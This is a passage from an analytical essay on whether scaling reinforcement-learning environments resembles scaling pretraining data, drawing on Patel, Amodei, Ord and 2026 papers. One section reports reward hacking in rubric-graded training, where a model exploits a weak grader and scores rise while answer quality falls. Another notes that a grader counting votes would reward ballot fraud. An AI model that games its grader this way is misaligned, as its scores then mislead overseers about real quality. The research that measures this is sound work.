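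Commercial demand also gives companies a reason to spend on environments for office software now. Even a company that expected models to learn well on the job in three years would want to sell a model that can make slides this year. This weakens Patel's inference that the spending is a sign that companies expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

### Work that a model cannot practise a thousand times

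As Patel describes it in the 2026 essay, the laboratories are betting on a version of the broad-transfer claim. They hope that a model trained in thousands of repeatable environments will learn to keep making progress on an open-ended task for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether the skills will carry over that far.

Patel is doubtful because a task must be what he calls "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator they can reset. Using a computer is easy to check, since an order on Etsy either went through or didn't, but progress has been slower than in programming. Patel thinks an underrated reason is that a thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a code repository, while Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Copies of websites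 solve that problem, but they cost money to make. He then asks what environment could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, or as good at building a space-launch company as Elon Musk.

Work of this kind has at least one of four properties, and each interferes with a different part of a training step.

| Outcome | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | A company that takes ten years to turn a profit | One attempt outlasts several generations of models |
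| Ambiguous | A novel | Competent graders disagree about the score |
| Unrepeatable | A day's trading | The model can't make eight attempts from the same starting point |
| Costly to grade | A design for a clinical trial | Each score takes weeks of experts' time, or a real trial |

The trading example shows why checkability is not enough. A trader can compute the day's profit by evening but cannot rerun the day to find out which trades were skilful.

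Running a Senate campaign has all four properties. To build an environment for it, a developer would first need a starting position: the state's voters, the candidate's record, the staff, the money in the bank and an opponent. Polls and public records could supply much of this, but not what a county chairman privately wants in return for his support.

The environment next needs a set of actions. The model could write speeches, buy advertising, schedule visits and telephone donors, with another language model playing whoever answers. The environment also needs rules for how people respond, and the developer has to invent these, because records of past campaigns show how voters reacted to the speeches that candidates gave, but not how they would have reacted to different ones. Simulated voters therefore behave according to the developer's theory of voters. A model that practised on them would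 learn that theory, including its mistakes, and would look for whatever appeals to simulated voters more than it would to real ones.

A grader that only counts votes can reward fraud. Johnson won his 1948 primary runoff by 87 votes out of nearly a million, and many historians believe that fraudulent ballots decided it. A grader that returned 1 for that campaign would reward ballot-stuffing along with everything Johnson did well. Replaying the 1948 race has another flaw, because the model's training data includes the result.

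Practice on real elections would avoid the invented voters, but learning from them would be very slow. Suppose better advice raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) would take about 1,560 campaigns with the better advice and 1,560 without it. Americans typically elect 33 or 34 senators every two years, so if each race supplied one campaign, the comparison would take nearly two centuries.

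### Learning within a long context

If broad training generalizes as Amodei intends, nobody has to build a training environment for the Senate campaign. Patel raised an objection, which he attributed to the AI researcher Richard Sutton, that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need bespoke environments for office software. Amodei replied that the comparison with a human employee is misleading. People start with brains shaped by evolution, while a model starts from random weights, so he places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. If so, inefficient training would not show that the finished model learns badly.

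He suggests that models can learn after release through their context, the text that a model can take into account at once. He says that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and that models adapt well to the text in their context. He calls this somewhat weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job. He thinks that it may be enough, together with broad training, for his "country of geniuses", but he isn't sure.

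Patel raised the example of his video editors, who take about six months to learn his taste and his audience's. Amodei expects a model to learn the same things by studying earlier interviews, past edits and viewers' reactions, and by asking questions, once it can use a computer reliably. He guessed this was one to three years away.

Keeping six months of work in a model's context may take a lot of memory. In his later essay, Patel notes that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. A hundred million tokens, the length he mentioned to Amodei in connection with six months of work, would take 32 terabytes for one user, which would fill 400 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Newer designs compress this a great deal, and Patel doubts that architecture is the real bottleneck. He is more concerned that a model loses whatever it learns in context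 unless someone gets it back into the weights.

Amodei also said that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare models for long projects, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, since Amodei was describing an engineering limit on the length of text. But if he is right, developers would need environments as long as the jobs, which would bring back the original difficulty for slow work.

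### Grading by rubric

When a language model grades an answer against a rubric, the score is the weight of the criteria it judges to be met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested how far such scores can be trusted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with either a weak or a strong model as the grader, and had three leading models check the grading.

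The weak grader's score rose quickly while the checkers' score levelled off. Early in training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak grader had newly accepted since the previous check. By the end, they rejected 65%. They rejected only 15% to 21% of the strong grader's new acceptances, with no upward trend, and the model trained with that grader kept improving on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians.

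A more accurate grader did not fix the rubric. The three checkers preferred the trained medical model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The exact figures are uncertain because the checkers are themselves language models and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

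*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to scoring answers by adding up points. A model can miss the decision that matters and earn the points back with advice nobody asked for, which is why the advice to call 911 came after 2,165 characters in one medical answer. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the lost quality, while shortening answers recovered almost none. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead hides a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't rely on a template.

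Rubrics therefore cover more tasks, but less accurately. They suit work such as making slides, where experts can recognise a good result. A rubric for the Senate campaign could check that the plan names its target voters and stays within budget, but if experts could reliably tell which of two sound plans would win, they would have little need for the model.

### Jobs made of checkable parts

A Senate campaign also has many tasks that a program can check, such as filing papers on time, balancing the accounts and removing duplicates from the donor list. Political judgement can be partly checked too, because a model can forecast next week's poll and be scored within days. Practice on these tasks would make a model useful to a campaign long before it could run the whole campaign.

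Combining the parts of a job is a further skill. If a job needs ten steps and a model gets each right 95% of the time, it completes all ten only about 60% of the time, unless it notices and fixes its mistakes. Simulated companies already offer some practice at combining steps. Deciding what the steps should be is the hardest part to include in such practice. A campaign manager who sees in September that the candidate is losing farmers has to choose between changing the message and giving up on the farmers, a choice that no list of parts includes. Barnett and colleagues similarly doubted that copying software would teach high-level management.

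### Models that learn during use

Research published in 2026 weakens Patel's dilemma because it shows models learning on the job to a limited degree. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn this way, defines continual learning as using experience to update an agent's stored notes and records, its weights, or both.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared these routes. It tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one Python library, managing files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting queries to a financial database. In each setting, the agent attempted the tasks in sequence and was scored on each one before it could learn from it, so any gain came from earlier tasks. Some versions kept earlier successful attempts in the context. Others updated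 the weights, either by GRPO or by self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the predictions it makes when it can also see a successful attempt or the grader's feedback.

| Average success | Weights fixed | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts in context | 28.8% | 37.0% | 27.1% |
| Successful attempts kept in context | 49.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

Most of the improvement came from keeping earlier attempts in the context, which supports Amodei. In his later essay, Patel had put his hopes partly in a kind of self-distillation, which didn't help on average here. But he had in mind a teacher with a long session's experience, and Mirtaheri and colleagues' teacher had much less.

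The gains varied widely between settings. Memory alone raised success in the laboratory from 15.6% to 53.2%, but on the database only from 28.5% to 32.7%. Learning on the job raised the average success rate by about 20 points but did not make this model's performance more even, since the standard deviation across the four settings was about 18 points before and 19 after. Four settings of different difficulty are too few to generalize from.

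Memory let the agent spend fewer steps looking things up, as an experienced employee would, but it also made the agent increasingly likely to submit database queries without trying them first. Adding GRPO restored much of that checking. This is some evidence that practice with graded tasks improves how a model uses its experience, although success rose by only a further 2.2 points.

The agent made 16 attempts at each task in fresh copies of the environment, and a grader scored every one. Patel's hard cases lack these conditions. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the more realistic assumption that an agent gets one attempt at each situation, because nobody can reset the world. Its system stores attempts and trains on them repeatedly. On an adversarial test, updating the weights carried over better to later tasks and caused less forgetting than learning in context did.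 Mirtaheri and colleagues found the opposite ranking, so the better method probably depends on the task.

Ordinary use does provide some grades. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that learn from whether a customer accepted a solution or an employee had to edit a draft. The model's weights stay fixed, and the system writes short lessons into a memory that the agent consults later. Companies are starting to sell systems that update the weights instead. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory raised $45 million, at a valuation of $300 million, for a platform that retrains open models on feedback from a customer's own software. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to teach models to analyse contracts and value businesses. Patel had observed that successful products of this type learned one thing from millions of users. The code editor Cursor, for example, learns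 which suggested edits people accept. Trajectory would be an exception if it works, but Inc. Russia gives no measurements of its results.

These signals suit work that somebody reviews within hours or days. A model could learn one laboratory's slides from them if the biologist corrects its mistakes, so they would address the macrophage example better than any prepared environment could. They help much less with a Senate campaign, where the candidate may approve every draft and still lose in November.

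## How the bet compares with the bet on pretraining data

Between 2018 and 2023, developers bet that pretraining a language model on far more text would make it more capable, and they were right. Scaling environments would be the same kind of bet if breadth worked the same way in both. In each case, a model is narrow because its training was narrow, and developers expect broader material to fix this. Under both bets, a model should also be weak where its training material is thin. R1's language mixing fits this expectation for text, and its weak software engineering fits it for environments. Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 relies on this similarity between the two bets.

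The two bets may be more alike than Amodei suggests. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, argues that pretraining doesn't generalize far either, and only seems to because predicting ordinary text involves a huge number of small tasks. A report on a football transfer, for example, gives a model practice in grammar, geography, sums of money and the motives of club owners. If this is right, pretraining succeeded largely by filling so many gaps that nobody noticed them individually. Environments could then succeed the same way if developers could get enough of them.

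The two kinds of material still differ in ways that affect how much breadth costs and what it returns.

| | Pretraining text | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mostly written by people for other purposes | Mostly built for training |
| Selection | Developers could use nearly everything they found | Developers decide what to build |
| Signal | A correction at every token | Usually one grade per rollout |
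| Measured law | Covers model size, amount of data and compute | Covers compute on a fixed set of tasks |
| Effect of a better model | The same text remains usable | Easy tasks stop teaching, and some hopeless ones start |

### Found text and built practice

Barnett and colleagues ask readers to imagine writing an entire pretraining corpus by hand, which would be impractical. Their replication training, in which models recreate existing programs, would allow environments to be built from existing material, as pretraining corpora are, but only for software.

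Developers now have models write some of their pretraining data instead of collecting all of it. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) cites research in which such synthetic text kept improving models even at very large scales, as long as it stayed diverse. The difference in origin between pretraining data and RL environments is therefore one of degree, but it is still large. When developers collected another billion web pages, they got material on subjects they had never thought about, at little extra cost, but another thousand coding environments will not happen to include a hospital billing office. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write rubrics, produce examples and explain their reasoning.

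Having to choose what to train on matters more for unevenness than the cost does. Sutskever complained that developers choose with benchmarks in mind, but a developer who ignored benchmarks would still have to choose. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that pretraining covered thousands of subjects nobody was aiming at, such as fashion advice and the politics of the Ming dynasty. Models that scored better on one subject therefore tended to improve on untested subjects too. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even the people who released them, and Ord expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning.

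Developers did make some choices about text. OpenAI, for example, used Reddit links to pick pages for GPT-2. Many developers now also add mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text resembling the work it will later practise. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains that the internet contains too few examples of an agent pursuing a goal step by step. But a crude filter over billions of pages still lets in a lot of material that nobody specifically chose. A web corpus lacks what people don't write about, whereas a collection of environments lacks what its builders didn't think of or couldn't grade. Developers could overlook less by drawing kinds of work at random from a list of occupations, but they still couldn't grade some of that work.

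### How much a grade can teach

Information theory measures what a message teaches by how surprising it is. The unit is the bit, the amount learned from the toss of a fair coin. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail grade carries on average at most

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. At a pass rate of 2%, a pass is worth 5.64 bits but happens only one time in fifty, and a failure is worth 0.029 bits because everyone expected it. The average is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.029, or about 0.14 bits. That figure is the same whether the rollout took ten tokens or a million.

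In an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares reinforcement learning with pretraining by imagining an answer that is one token long. Pretraining gives the model the right token even if it would have predicted another, which provides −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the right token. In reinforcement learning, the model samples a token, and the feedback shows only whether that token was right.

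| Chance of the right answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail grade | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 9.97 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 5.64 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The grade provides more information than a pretraining label once the model is right more than half the time. Patel thinks this helps little, because scaling laws suggest that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Going from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to 100% would then take five equal steps, and the rise from 50% to 100% is about a third of the last step.

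Long rollouts make the gap much wider. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much about the next token, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. He checks this against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training text. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model can store about 3 bits per token. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a grade, and an agent on a task that takes a person an hour or two might write a million. Spread over those tokens, the grade provides less than 0.0001 bits per token for the reasoning model and less than 0.000001 for the agent.

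When a model makes 64 attempts at the kind of task that environment builders aim for, with a pass rate of 2%, the 64 grades together carry at most about 9 bits. Ord estimates that a model can get that much information from three tokens of ordinary text, whereas the 64 attempts might run to 640,000 tokens.

DeepSeek's figures allow the same comparison for a whole training run. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts as at most 5.3 million bits, or about 53 bits per chip-hour over 101,000 chip-hours. Pretraining the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.7 million chip-hours. At 3 bits a token, it supplied about 17 million bits per chip-hour, some 320,000 times as much.

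These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less in both kinds of training. Graders can raise the limit for environments by giving partial credit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine-grained score. Neither point is enough to close such a large gap between the two.

### Whether the few bits are worth more

Two-thirds of a megabyte of grades nevertheless raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 points, more than one would have predicted from the number of bits alone.

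Ord and Patel both accept that the bits may differ in value. Most of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, has little to do with getting a job done, while a grade bears directly on whether the job got done. Patel adds that even when the internet contains instructions for a task, it rarely contains the reasoning people used to catch and correct their mistakes, which a model also needs to learn.

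*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* takes this further and treats most of pretraining's bits as noise for any one task. It compares reinforcement learning with training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token. That training supplies a signal at every token, so it should easily beat reinforcement learning if the number of bits were what mattered. The essay reports that it does worse in practice, but cites no experiment.

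Better evidence that reinforcement learning gives a model few bits of information comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which developers freeze a model's weights and train a small set of additional ones. Thinking Machines used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning worked as well with only 3 million added parameters as it did when it could change every weight. When the company instead trained models to imitate large sets of examples, small sets of added weights lacked enough capacity and did worse than training every weight.

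One reason such a small change helps so much may be that it mostly affects which method a model chooses, and a choice among eight methods takes only three bits of information. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. It sorted the model's answers to 240 questions by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic reduction. After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the strategy was new to the model.

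This account also explains why transfer is patchy. A preference for working through cases systematically, for example, will help on other tasks where that approach works and hurt on tasks where it doesn't. Transfer also depends on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems as Qwen, and on many tasks outside mathematics the two models' scores moved in opposite directions.

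The reply about valuable bits is therefore persuasive for the tasks a model practises, and it supports the gap-filling claim. It supports the broad-transfer claim much less, because each bit's value comes from being specific to one task. Ord guesses that the shortage of information will show up as a lack of breadth rather than depth. He recalls that DeepMind's agents learned individual Atari games to a superhuman level, but practice on one game usually interfered with learning another.

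Patel suggests why a grade might even work against breadth. A model may solve a problem by thinking about the best approach, or by matching it to a familiar type and applying the usual trick. Both earn a grade of 1. The trick is much more likely to turn up in a handful of attempts, so training makes it more common and the careful approach even rarer. Varied environments in which the trick fails would help only if the model sometimes tried the careful approach.

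### Curves that level off

Developers could spend heavily on pretraining because they knew roughly what they would get. A pretrained model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of text and the compute used, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The relationship held over several orders of magnitude, so developers could use small experiments to predict the result of a large one.

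Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent and spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on it. They found that a curve that levels off fitted better than a power law:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)ᴮ)

Here *R* is the pass rate after *C* hours of training, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

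The table uses invented values: a start of 30%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 hours and a *B* of 2, which is close to the value Khatri and colleagues found. The last column adds 9 points for every doubling of compute and matches the curve exactly in the first three rows.

| Hours of chip time | Curve that levels off | Steady gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 36.0% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 45% |
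| 20,000 | 54.0% | 54% |
| 40,000 | 58.2% | 63% |
| 80,000 | 59.5% | 72% |

A developer who stopped at 20,000 hours could not tell which column later results would follow. Cheng and colleagues had this problem with real models. They fitted both kinds of curve to the first 200 steps of training, where the two often looked almost the same, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steady gain, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to problems from the same set as the training problems, so the weaker predictions for coding and planning suggest that such laws may be less reliable for unfamiliar work.

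Pass rates level off partly because they can't exceed 100%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the benchmark scores a model can reach after further training also level off as pretraining compute grows. But the best ceiling Khatri and colleagues found for the 8-billion-parameter model was about 61%, so something other than the 100% limit was holding it back. They could raise the ceiling by using a larger model, letting it write longer answers or calculating its final layer more precisely.

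None of these laws predicts what another environment would add. The formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, and Khatri and colleagues increased compute by training repeatedly on the same 52,000 or so mathematics problems. Supporters of more environments would say that a model that levels off after many passes may need different problems. Adding environments would produce a new curve, perhaps with a higher *A*, but Khatri and colleagues left laws for the amount of training data to future work.

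*Agent-World* (2026) reports one of the longest series of measurements of performance by number of environments. As the number rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. This gives a scaling curve for one method of building environments, as RLVE does for puzzles. A general scaling law would need a standard unit. Tokens are similar enough to serve as that unit for pretraining data, but researchers use "environment scaling" to mean several different things, as Zhang and colleagues complain.

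Developers could therefore predict the returns from more pretraining data much better than they can predict the returns from more RL environments. This may change, because researchers could measure how the performance ceiling varies with the variety of environments if a developer paid for the training runs.

### The price of more compute

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates how much compute further gains from reinforcement learning would take. In OpenAI's chart for o1, the AIME score rose from about 33% to 66% when the company used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 80% when the model thought for 100 times as long. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning thus gave about half the gain of a tenfold increase in thinking time, and going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute.

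Ord then combined this with estimates that increasing pretraining 100-fold, roughly the step from one numbered GPT to the next, helps about as much as increasing thinking 1,000-fold. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does for the same gain, so matching one such step would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

Early increases in reinforcement learning added relatively little to total training compute only because the starting amount was tiny. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used under 4% as much compute as pretraining its base model, so a tenfold increase would have raised the total by about a third. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning could not deliver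 gains for little extra compute for much longer.

Ord's estimate relies on a few charts, one of which had no numbers on its compute axis, and mostly on one mathematics test. Models improved greatly in the following year, but companies haven't published enough to show how much of that came from reinforcement-learning compute. Ord, too, was measuring the return on compute. If better or more varied environments raise the limit on performance or increase the gain from added compute, a developer can improve its models without the enormous increases in compute he describes. His argument is therefore a reason to look for better environments, as long as they have one of those effects.

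The payoff from each bet also depends on the other. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where it was practical to vary both stages. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and performed better after the same amount of it. For the smallest model tested this way, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text also benefited more from reinforcement learning after longer pretraining. If this holds for large models, environments and text are complements, and more of one makes the other more valuable.

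### Tasks that wear out

The same web page can help pretrain any number of models, and developers don't need to show a model easy pages before hard ones. Order matters a great deal with environments. Khatri and colleagues stopped using any problem once the model had passed it at least 90% of the time, and the ceiling on the model's performance rose.

The next model can start again on the same text, whereas many of the old environments will be too easy for it. Text does become less informative as models improve. Ord estimates that the information per token falls from 16 bits to about 3, and Patel notes that part of what remains can't be learned, such as how to finish a sentence about an unknown person's favourite colour.

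Unlike pretraining data, an environment can become more useful as models improve. A task that a model passes 0.1% of the time provides about 0.01 bits of information per attempt, and if better pretraining raises the pass rate to 10%, the same task provides about 40 times as much. Developers therefore have reason to keep their hardest environments for later models. The dependence of an environment's value on the model being trained in it is a difference in kind from pretraining data, but it doesn't always count against environments.

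### Rollouts as text and models as builders

In practice, developers combine the two kinds of training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how R1 learned to imitate 600,000 worked solutions, which were successful attempts by an earlier version of the model that had already been through a round of reinforcement learning. The grades had helped produce text, and a model could then learn from every token of it.

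*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for controlling machines in the physical world, calls reinforcement learning an expensive way to scale up reasoning. Its developers had the trained model make four attempts at each question, kept those that passed the grader, and favoured questions on which the attempts agreed. They then trained the original pretrained model on the resulting data. *SAIL* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific work. Its developers train separate specialists by imitation, reinforcement learning or both, and have them teach a single student, which is then trained further with reinforcement learning.

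Reuse means a developer can run the inefficient search once and pass on the results with little compute. It could also make gaps easier to fill, since a team can train a specialist in tax without changing the main model until the end. But reuse doesn't add breadth by itself, because the solutions, however many are collected, cover only the problems that somebody set and graded.

Models also help build environments, which could change the economics more. A better model can write more and harder tasks, whereas people don't write more text because models have improved. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) tested models on 50 of DeepSeek's model-generated tool-use tasks. The model that generated the tasks solved only 12%, and the best closed models solved up to 62%. A model can therefore help create tasks that it mostly can't solve, because writing a problem with a checkable answer is often easier than solving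 it.

If each generation of models builds better environments for the next, the supply of environments could grow with capability. Environments would then have an advantage over pretraining text, which is limited by how much people have written. The growth would probably be uneven, however. A model that is weak at tax can't reliably tell a good return from a bad one, so it will write poor graders for tax. It will be best at building environments for programming, where it needs them least. Experts would have to keep supplying judgement in weak areas until the model could judge well enough itself.

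### The strongest case for each answer

The strongest argument that the two bets are the same is that pretraining worked through broad coverage, not a special power to generalize. Its text covered an enormous range of small tasks, and models were good at what it covered. On this view, environments have looked narrow because developers started with two subjects out of thousands. Each grade carries little information, but that matters less than it appears to, since pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and the grades only have to direct it. As models take over building environments and developers turn successful rollouts into text, practice will become as plentiful as web pages once were, and wider coverage will close the gaps as it did in pretraining.

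The strongest argument that the two bets differ is that the web's breadth was free and unplanned. Nobody at OpenAI had to think of tax returns for text about them to end up in GPT-3's training data, because people had already argued about tax online for their own reasons. No such stock of graded practice exists for most work. Somebody has to think of each kind of task, build an environment for it and decide what counts as success, and models are least able to help with the kinds that are hardest to grade. Each attempt gives at most one bit of information about that one task, whereas a page of text teaches a model a little about many things. More money can buy a great deal of practice, but that practice will tend to be in areas where developers and their models can already recognise good work.
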